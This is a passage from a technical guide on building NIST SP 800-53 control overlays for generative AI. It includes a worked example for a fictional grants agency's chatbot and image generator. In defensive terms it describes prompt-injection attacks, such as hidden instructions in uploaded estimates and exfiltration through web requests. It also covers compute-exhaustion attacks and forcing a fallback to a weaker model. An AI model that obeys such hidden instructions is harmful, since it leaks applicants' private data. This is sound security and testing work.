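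Attackers can also exploit the budgets themselves. If the whole firm shares one budget, a single user can use it up and lock everyone else out. Even with personal budgets, a poisoned document can use up the budget of the analyst who retrieves it. The application should therefore record which documents were in the context whenever reasoning runs unusually long, so that the firm can remove the poisoned document and restore the analyst's budget. It should also set the reasoning limit based only on the analyst's question, since an attacker may have written the retrieved text.

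### Image size, steps and number

The computation an image generator needs depends mainly on image size and the number of denoising steps. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (Iyengar, Han et al., 2025) measured the energy that the FLUX model used for the same 100 prompts at different settings. Generating 1024×1024-pixel images in 50 steps took 26 times as much energy as generating 256×256-pixel images in 10 steps.

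In *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (2025), increasing image size from 512×512 to 1024×1024 multiplied energy use by 1.3 to 4.7, depending on the model, so an operator has to measure its own model. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) adds that users can often choose such settings, and that a video can take roughly 10 to 100 times as much energy as an image.

A limit on requests is even less effective for images than for text because one request can generate several images, as OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains. A limit on the number of images works better but ignores differences in their price. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1.5* lists prices from $0.009 to $0.20 per image, depending on size and quality.

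An image budget is easier to enforce than a text budget because the request specifies the size, steps and number of images. The application can work out the cost and refuse the request before generating anything. An operator can also fix the number of steps, and few users would miss being able to choose it.

### Stolen keys

The provider of a hosted model identifies each paying customer by an API key, a secret string that the customer's application sends with every request. Someone who steals the key from a public code repository or an infected laptop can send requests straight to the provider. The firm's per-user budgets don't apply to these requests because they bypass its application.

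The provider's limits may be far too high to prevent runaway costs. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page lists a limit of 250 images a minute for customers in the top tier. If each image cost $0.20, the highest listed price for the older model, a thief using the key at that rate would spend $50 a minute, or $72,000 a day. OpenAI also raises limits automatically as a customer spends more, so the thief's spending might raise them further.

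A firm should therefore set a spending limit with the provider and find out whether reaching it stops requests or only sends an email. If requests stop, a stolen key causes an outage instead of a growing bill, which is usually better for a staff assistant. The firm should also use a separate key for each application, so that it can tell which key was stolen from the sudden rise in spending and cancel it without shutting down the other applications.

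### When the model isn't there

On 18 November 2025, a faulty file disrupted the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. The disruption affected ChatGPT and Claude, among other services. Most traffic flowed normally again after about three hours, and Cloudflare recovered fully after nearly six. An operator that used one of these services and kept the other as a backup could have lost both at once. Before choosing a backup provider, an operator should ask which networks and data centres both providers share.

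Providers also withdraw models permanently. OpenAI offers dated snapshots, which let a customer stay on one version of a model so that its behaviour remains consistent, but a snapshot lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. The firm needs enough notice of a withdrawal to repeat its tests on the replacement. If it has downloaded the model's weights, it can keep using the old model indefinitely, although nobody may be maintaining the software around it.

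A service can fail even while every server is working. If a new output filter blocks any answer that mentions money laundering, the firm's compliance staff can no longer use the assistant, but a monitor that checks only whether the assistant responds will report no fault. The operator should track the share of legitimate requests that get a useful answer, along with the filter's false alarm rate.

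An attacker can provoke such blocking deliberately. Gu and colleagues report that short safety warnings, played into a robot's audio channel, made it halt in up to 98.3% of attempts. No one seems to have measured the same attack on an office assistant, but the method would carry over easily. A broker could write a research note on ACME with a sentence that trips the firm's injection detector. If the application then refuses the whole request instead of discarding that note, nobody can get an answer about ACME.

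### What the catalogue requires

SC-5 (denial-of-service protection) is in every baseline, but the organisation specifies which kinds of attack the control covers. A firm could satisfy it by protecting against floods of network traffic and do nothing about 30,000-token answers. No baseline includes the controls that would help more.

SC-6 (resource availability) fits token budgets best because it calls for allocating resources by priority or quota. SC-5(2), on capacity and redundancy, needs more care because software that automatically adds capacity under load can turn an attack that would have slowed the service into one that makes it more expensive to run.

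NIST's attack codes don't fit well either. Its list of example risks for generative AI leaves out resource exhaustion, and Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014) only under predictive AI. For generative AI, their index lists availability attacks through poisoning and prompt injection. Those categories cover a decoy in a web page, but not a customer who asks very expensive questions.

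The baselines below come from NIST's 2020 document.

| Control | Baselines | What an overlay could add |
|---|---|---|
| SC-5 | All | Count requests that cause excessive computation as denial of service |
| SC-5(2) | None | A ceiling on automatic scaling |
| SC-5(3) (detection and monitoring) | None | Alerts on tokens per request, per user and per retrieved document |
| SC-6 | None | Budgets in tokens, or in size, steps and number for images |
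| IA-5 (authenticator management) | All | A separate key and spending limit for each application |
| SA-9 (external system services) | All | A minimum notice period before a model version disappears |
| SA-22 (unsupported system components) | All | Treat a withdrawn model version as an unsupported component |
| CP-2 (contingency plan) | All | Name a fallback and who decides to switch |
| CP-2(7) (coordination with external providers) | None | Check the provider's recovery plan against the firm's own |
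| CP-4 (contingency plan testing) | All | Run the application on the fallback |

### A fallback is a different system

The fallback for a staff assistant may be an ordinary keyword search of the document store, provided it respects the same permissions. Analysts can manage with that for an afternoon. An application that has to keep generating answers needs a second model, either from another provider or on the firm's own server.

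A firm's test results apply only to the model it tested, even if the login page, document store and system prompt stay the same when it changes models. Gray Swan's benchmark showed that models differ widely in their resistance to injection, and they also differ in their susceptibility to resource exhaustion. On one set of puzzles from Liu and colleagues, Kimi-K2 produced an average of 2,689 tokens and MiniMax-M2 produced an average of 30,924.

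Less obvious settings may also stop working. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same token budget allows more or less text. A smaller maximum context might cut off the end of a long document or part of the system prompt. A filter tuned to one model's writing may miss the other's mistakes. The second provider may keep logs longer than the firm's contract with the first allows.

An attacker can exploit these differences by forcing the switch. If the application changes models automatically whenever the main one is slow, someone who knows that the fallback is easier to fool can slow the main model with compute-heavy requests and then attack the fallback.

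The operator should therefore run the same security tests on the fallback as on the main model, and repeat them whenever either model changes. Under CP-4, the operator can also send real work to the fallback for an hour every few months to find problems such as an expired key or a missing permission before an outage. If the fallback does worse on the prompt injection tests, the application can still use it to summarise documents, but should disconnect the tools that send email or change files until the main model returns.

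## A worked overlay, with tests for its controls

The overlay below is an example for a fictional agency, and its wording and limits are not binding. Only the control codes, their names and their baseline assignments come from NIST.

The agency pays grants for housing repairs and has 5,000 staff. They use a chatbot, hosted by an outside company, to look up policy and summarise applications. It retrieves passages from the agency's document store and the web. The twelve-person communications team makes pictures for leaflets with an image generator hosted by a second company.

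### Use case and risks

The agency follows the four steps from NIST's webinar, starting with the use case. The chatbot fits NIST's planned use case because it is a third-party model that retrieves from both internal and web sources. The image generator doesn't fit, so the agency has to assess it separately.

A leak of applicants' incomes and medical details would do serious harm, and so would a wrong decision on a grant. A day without the chatbot would be a nuisance. The agency therefore rates confidentiality and integrity moderate and availability low, which makes this a moderate-impact system.

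NIST lists SI-10 (information input validation) among the controls that support only integrity, and the low baseline omits it. An agency with a low integrity rating could therefore drop SI-10 even if it worried about leaks. Dropping it was already doubtful for ordinary software, since SQL injection can leak data, and is plainly wrong for a chatbot that may follow instructions hidden in its input. The example overlay keeps SI-10 whatever the integrity rating.

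In the second step, the agency looks for risks specific to these two applications. Every applicant uploads documents for the chatbot to read, so an outsider could hide instructions in one, such as a builder's estimate. A caseworker could get an answer drawn from a colleague's disciplinary file, or send a letter quoting a rule that the model made up. The communications team could publish a realistic picture of a collapsed house that readers mistake for news.

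The chatbot can't send email, but it can still leak data through the web. As in the ShadowLeak attack, a hidden instruction could get it to fetch a web address that contains an applicant's income. The agency therefore has the application search the web first, using only words the caseworker typed. Once an internal passage is in the context, the application makes no more web requests in that conversation. A caseworker who wants to look up something from a file online has to start a new conversation, which is annoying but worth it.

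### The controls

The third step is to select and tailor controls. NIST (2025) updated the catalogue in August 2025 without changing the baselines, so the 2020 baseline tables still apply. The table here shows only part of what a complete overlay would contain. Its last four rows list needs that no control in the catalogue meets.

| Control | Stage | Property protected | In moderate baseline | Change made | Responsible |
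|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Deployment | Confidentiality | Yes | Check the user's rights before each search | Agency |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Deployment | Confidentiality | Yes | No web requests once an internal passage is in the context | Agency |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Deployment | Confidentiality | Yes | Record versions of models and documents instead of copying text | Agency |
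| CA-8, penetration testing | Deployment, outputs | All three | No (high only) | Testers know the defences and adapt to them | Outside testers |
| CM-4(2), verification of controls | Deployment | All three | Yes | Retest after a change of model, prompt, filter or source | Agency, with notice from providers |
| IR-4, incident handling | Deployment, outputs | All three | Yes | Include harmful outputs that had no attacker | Agency and providers |
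| SA-9, external system services | Training, deployment | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes | No training on the agency's prompts, documents or photographs | Providers |
| SC-6, resource availability | Deployment | Availability | No | Token budget for each person, image budget for the team | Agency |
| SI-10, information input validation | Deployment | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes | Limits on successful injections and on alarms | Agency |
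| SI-10(5), trusted sources and approved formats | Deployment | Integrity | No | Search an applicant's files only within that applicant's case | Agency |
| SI-15, information output filtering | Outputs | Confidentiality, integrity | No | A list of forbidden outputs and a limit on misses | Agency for text, both for images |
| SR-3, supply chain controls and processes | Training | Integrity | Yes | Evidence of where the model and its training data came from | Providers |
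| None: separating instructions from data inside the model | Deployment | All three | – | AC-3 and AC-4 limit the damage | Agency accepts the remaining risk |
| None: making free-text answers true | Outputs | Integrity | – | Caseworkers check quoted rules against the manual | Agency |
| None: proving which hosted model answered | Deployment | Integrity | – | Provider reports the version with each answer | Provider |
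| None: establishing the consent of people in a picture | Outputs | None of the three | – | Ban realistic pictures of identifiable people | Agency |

SA-9(7), on customer-controlled integrity checks, comes closest to filling the gap for hosted models. But those checks cover the agency's information while a provider holds it, and don't identify the model that processed a request.

### Two entries in full

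A limit is binding only if it is in the right part of an entry, because NIST has assessors judge a control against its completed statement, with every parameter filled in. AC-3 has no parameters. It requires organisations to "enforce approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources" under their access policies, as reproduced in Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*. SI-15 has one parameter, according to Open Security Architecture, which lists the programs whose output the organisation will check. Neither control has a parameter for a time limit or an error rate.

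NIST's baselines document cautions organisations not to change a control's intent or original language when they add detail to it. Both entries therefore leave NIST's sentence unchanged and add sentences after it. They identify the relevant attacks by name instead of by taxonomy code, because NIST is revising the taxonomy.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-3, Access Enforcement |
| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
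| Life-cycle phases | Model deployment; model maintenance |
| Assumptions | The document store has a current list of who may open each file. Staff log in through the agency's own system. The search index is on the agency's servers, and the provider's own document search is off. |
| Addition to the requirement | Before each search, the application finds out which documents the user may open at that moment and searches only those. It puts no passage from any other internal document in the context. |
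| Parameters | None in AC-3. Under AC-3(8), changes to a user's rights take effect in the search within 15 minutes. |
| Discussion | The program that builds the index may read every file, but each search runs with the user's rights. When a user loses access to a file, the application removes its passages from that user's open conversations. If several people share a conversation, the search covers only files that all of them may open. When a search finds nothing, the reply is the same whether or not a restricted file exists. Web pages have no access list, so AC-4 and SI-10 cover them instead. |
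| Related controls | AC-3(8), revocation of access authorisations; AC-6(8), privilege levels for code execution |
| Further reading | The agency's file access policy |
| Relevant attacks | Data extraction; compromise of connected resources |

The second entry uses SI-15 twice with different limits, once for the chatbot and once for the image generator, which NIST calls iteration. The limit for images is looser because the team makes far fewer of them and a press officer looks at each one before publication.

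| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Control | SI-15, Information Output Filtering |
| In the moderate baseline | No |
| Life-cycle phases | Model deployment; model maintenance |
| Assumptions | The application can hold back an answer or picture until the check is complete. The agency has a written list of forbidden outputs, with a named owner. |
| Parameters | Programs: (a) the staff chatbot; (b) the communications team's image generator |
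| Addition to the requirement | The filter finishes its check before the user sees the output. In tests of forbidden outputs, it misses no more than (a) 1% or (b) 5%, at 95% confidence. It blocks no more than (a) 10 of 10,000 ordinary answers or (b) 5 of 100 ordinary pictures. |
| Discussion | For the chatbot, forbidden outputs include identity numbers from outside the case in hand, active code, and links taken from retrieved text. For the image generator, they include nudity, realistic pictures of identifiable people, and realistic disasters. Fixed rules handle code and links, and a classifier handles what the rules can't describe. The application tells the user that it has blocked something and offers a review by a person. Alerts contain a record number instead of the blocked text. |
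| Related controls | SI-4, system monitoring; AU-9, protection of audit information |
| Further reading | The agency's list of forbidden outputs; the image provider's content rules |
| Relevant attacks | Data extraction; indirect prompt injection; misaligned outputs; misuse |

### Comparing the list with what exists

The last step is the gap analysis. Four of the twelve controls are not in the moderate baseline. The agency checks whether the other eight cover the chatbot and finds that several don't, which a comparison of control codes alone would miss.

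The document store enforces AC-3, but the index program logs in as an administrator and the search ignores permissions. The server's logs show who used the chatbot but not which files it retrieved. Under the incident plan, staff disconnect the infected computer, but this doesn't help when the model runs on a provider's machines. Before signing the contract, the agency reviewed the chatbot company's finances but never asked who trained the model.

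A central office runs some controls for the whole agency. NIST warns that two controls with the same code may have different parameter values, so a system can't safely inherit one without checking its values. For example, the central office might keep all logs for three years, which could be sensible for login records but is far too long for conversations about applicants' health.

Other controls are shared with a provider, and NIST notes that this creates a risk if the division of work is unclear. For example, the image provider blocks nudity, but if it and the agency each assume the other checks for real people, neither will. The table's last column needs to be specific enough to prevent this.

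### From a success rate to a limit on attempts

In its baselines document, NIST explains that assessors have traditionally marked each control as satisfied or not satisfied. This works for AC-3. Testers can set up 20 accounts with different rights and have each ask 50 questions about files it may not open. If any of the 1,000 resulting searches returns a passage from those files, the control fails, because the code or the permission list contains a fault that somebody can find and correct.

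An injection detector or output filter will sometimes fail without any such fault, so the agency has to decide how often is too often. Suppose a hidden instruction has a 1% chance of succeeding each time the model reads it, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

An attacker can get those 100 attempts from a single web page if 100 caseworkers retrieve it. With five retrievals, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The illustration therefore sets a limit of five. Once an outside document or page has entered the context five times, the application stops using it until a person has reviewed it. If the page changes, it needs a new review. The agency can approve a few heavily used sites in advance, such as the one with the building code, to reduce the reviewers' workload.

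The formula is only a guide, because repeated attempts with one document are rarely independent. The limit still helps against a page that works nearly every time, because someone looks at it sooner.

### How many tests are enough

The agency doesn't know the true rate and has to estimate it from tests. If a filter really missed 1% of forbidden outputs, it would get through 300 independent tests without a miss only about 5% of the time:

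0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

So if the filter makes no mistakes in 300 representative tests, the agency can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, provided none of them finds a mistake. SI-15 therefore needs 300 mistake-free tests for the chatbot's 1% limit and 60 for the image generator's 5% limit.

One miss in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. The agency could allow for one miss by planning about 475 tests, but it has to choose the number before testing starts. If testers keep adding tests until the result looks good, they will eventually pass some filters that should have failed.

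The hardest condition to meet is that the tests be representative. If the agency makes three hundred tests by rewording ten attacks thirty times each, it learns little more than it would from ten tests. The tests also have to resemble the agency's work, because a filter that catches identity numbers in English emails may miss them in a scanned Spanish repair estimate.

For web pages, the agency also wants to know what a persistent attacker could achieve. It is better to test whole campaigns than to prove a very low success rate for each attempt, because converting that rate into a campaign rate would again assume that attempts are independent. In each campaign, an attacker gets 100 attempts and may learn from earlier failures. If 59 representative campaigns all fail, which takes 5,900 attempts, the agency can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of such campaigns would succeed. The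 illustration uses this bound as the injection limit in SI-10.

A campaign succeeds if it gets private data out. To test whether that can happen, the agency puts invented applicants with unique reference numbers in the document store, and testers try to get one of those numbers to a server they control. This checks the detector, the AC-4 rule and the output filter together. NIST calls such a group of controls a capability and points out that one control can fail without the whole capability failing. For example, if the detector misses an instruction but AC-4 blocks the web request, no data leaks. The agency needs a separate test for altered answers because AC-4 doesn't prevent them.

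### The cost of false alarms

Suppose staff send 200,000 prompts a day, or 40 each, and 20 of those prompts contain an attack. The detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal prompts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Normal prompts | About 2,000 | About 197,980 | 199,980 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs two minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all takes 67 hours of work a day. Analysts would probably start closing alarms without reading them, including the 18 real ones.

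The agency should therefore start with the number of alarms it can handle. Two analysts could check about 400 a day, which allows a false alarm rate of roughly 0.2%. The agency raises the detector's threshold until it meets that limit and then measures how many attacks it still catches. If the number caught falls from 18 to 12, the agency has to choose between buying a better detector and hiring more analysts. The measured catch rate is also somewhat uncertain, because a detector that catches 90 of 100 test attacks could have a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

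In the predictive outline's sample entry for SI-4(2), NIST leaves alert thresholds to each organisation. The illustration puts the limit of 400 alarms a day in SI-10, next to the injection limit, so that nobody can adjust one without seeing the effect on the other. An alarm limit is also easier to check in daily use than a catch rate, because analysts can count alarms but would not know the total number of attacks (20 in the illustration).

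The application could answer a flagged prompt without web access and alert an analyst only after one person triggers three flags in a day. If false alarms were spread randomly across the 5,000 staff, about 40 people would reach three on a typical day. They won't be quite random, because a lawyer who pastes in contracts full of instructions will trigger more than most. The application should also count flags for each document. Otherwise, a poisoned page that 50 people each retrieve once would never cause an alert.

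### Attackers who know the defences

All these calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones tested. In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to published defences and got past most of them, including some that had stopped nearly every attack in earlier tests.

The agency therefore needs two kinds of test. The first is a fixed set of attacks, which lets it compare one version of the chatbot with the next. The agency keeps this set private so that a provider can't train a model or detector on it. The second is an exercise by outside testers who know the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, and who change their methods as they go.

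The 300-test rule doesn't apply to such an exercise, because the testers choose whatever seems most likely to work. The parameters therefore describe effort. In the illustration, two testers have ten working days each year and every document an insider could get. The control fails if they extract an invented applicant's details by any route. If they don't, the agency has learned that two skilled people couldn't do it in the time allowed, which is useful but doesn't establish a failure rate.

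CA-8 is only in the high baseline, and CA-8(2) (red team exercises) isn't in any baseline. Under the catalogue's rules, an organisation that selects an enhancement must also select its base control, so the agency can't add CA-8(2) alone. In the illustration, the agency selects CA-8 and describes the adaptive testing there.

### Testing again after an update

Under CM-4(2), organisations check after a change that the affected controls still work. A new model could affect nearly every control in a chatbot except the login. The illustration requires the fixed tests after any change to the model version, system prompt, detector, filter or search settings, and whenever the agency adds a source of documents. They are also required every month, in case a provider changes something without saying so. In its sample entry for SC-7(10), NIST suggests basing the frequency of tests for data theft on how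 sensitive the data is and how much the organisation depends on the system.

Running 5,900 attempts at $0.009 a question costs about $53, so computing costs are no reason to skip a retest. Writing good attacks costs much more, but the agency can reuse the fixed set.

A small difference between versions may be luck, even if the old version fails 3 of 1,000 tests and the new one fails 8. Testers should run the same attacks on both versions and look at each attack where the results differ. If all five extra failures involve text hidden in spreadsheets, they have probably found a real weakness. If the five have nothing in common, the testers should repeat each attack several times on both versions.

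The agency can compare versions only while both are available. The contract under SA-9 should therefore require the provider to keep the old version running for at least 30 days after the new one arrives. This also lets the agency go back to the old version if the tests fail.

### Logs that don't leak

Investigators need a good record of what the chatbot read and did. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without logs of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, an organisation may find it hard to prove what data was accessed. But a log containing all of that would be one of the agency's most sensitive files. MeriTalk reports that participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents identified the same conflict.

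In the illustration, the everyday log records the user, the time, the model version, the filter scores, and the number and version of each internal document in the context, but none of the documents' text. An investigator with permission to open the documents can reconstruct the text the model received from them, as long as the document store keeps old versions. The application saves a copy of each web page it retrieves, because the page's owner can change it after an attack. These copies reveal little because the pages were public, but the list of pages someone read still needs protection.

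The prompts and answers themselves stay in a second, encrypted log for 30 days. Opening it requires two people under AU-9(5) (dual authorisation), which is not in any baseline. AU-3(3), which limits personal details in logs, is only in the privacy baseline, so an agency that applied only the moderate security baseline would not have this limit.

Replacing an identity number with its hash offers less protection than it seems to, because a computer can hash all billion possible nine-digit numbers and look for a match. The log should use a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without the secret key, or leave the number out.

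The log also has to record changes to the safeguards. AWS advises investigators to look for removed or modified guardrails and for tampering with the logging. If someone turned off the output filter for an hour, the agency would want to know who did it and which answers went out in that time.

### When something goes wrong

More than 400 people took part in the workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to incident response, and may split the new material into one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on harm that occurs without an attack. NIST has set no deadlines, so the agency has to adapt its own plan for now.

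Its plan should cover both kinds of harm. If the communications team publishes a realistic picture of a collapsed house and residents call the emergency services, someone has to withdraw the picture and issue a correction, even though there was no attack. The example overlay treats this as an incident under IR-4.

The agency should be careful about borrowing a narrower definition of an incident. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. That distinction makes sense for companies that study how agents behave in training, but if the agency used the definition for its whole plan, it would leave out the builder's estimate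 with hidden instructions. Staff also usually don't know the cause when an incident starts.

Suppose a caseworker asks for a summary of one application and the answer includes another applicant's income. The search may have ignored permissions, a document may have contained hidden instructions, or the provider may have mixed up two customers' requests. The model may even have invented a figure that happens to match.

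The duty officer first preserves the evidence, including the conversation, both logs, the saved web pages and the current settings. The officer then contains the fault by revoking the chatbot's access to the document store and the web, which stops further retrieval even though the agency can't touch the provider's machines. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants thought isolating a single machine might not be enough for agents that use several connected services. It also reports that the NIST report identifies credential revocation as an area needing more attention. Caseworkers go back to searching the manuals by keyword. Because a fault can spread faster than people react, the agency could also have the application automatically cut off web access after three blocked answers that used the same page. IR-4(5) covers this kind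 of automatic shutdown but is not in any baseline.

Next, investigators try to reproduce the answer. Running the request once more proves very little, because the model may answer differently each time. If the fault appears in 2% of runs, 50 runs would miss it 36% of the time:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

About 150 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The runs should use the same model version, settings and documents, in a copy of the system that can't reach the web. If the fault never appears, it may still have been real. For example, a mix-up between customers on the provider's servers wouldn't recur in a separate copy.

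The agency needs the provider's help to check for that. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification and commitments on evidence. In the illustration, the provider has 24 hours to supply the model version, recent changes and its own records for the relevant request numbers, and must keep those records until the agency releases them. IR-6(3), which is in the moderate baseline, also requires the agency to give the provider information about the incident.

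Correcting the fault doesn't remove the leaked income from the caseworker's saved conversation, the encrypted log or the provider's records. IR-9 (information spillage response) covers such copies, but it isn't in any baseline. An overlay should add IR-9 and require a list of every place where conversations are stored. The agency can delete the copies once investigators and lawyers no longer need them.

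Before restoring access, the team adds the incident to the fixed set of tests and runs the whole set again. If the cause was a permission fault, one clean run of the AC-3 test is enough. If it was a hidden instruction, the chatbot must pass all 59 campaigns before it regains web access.
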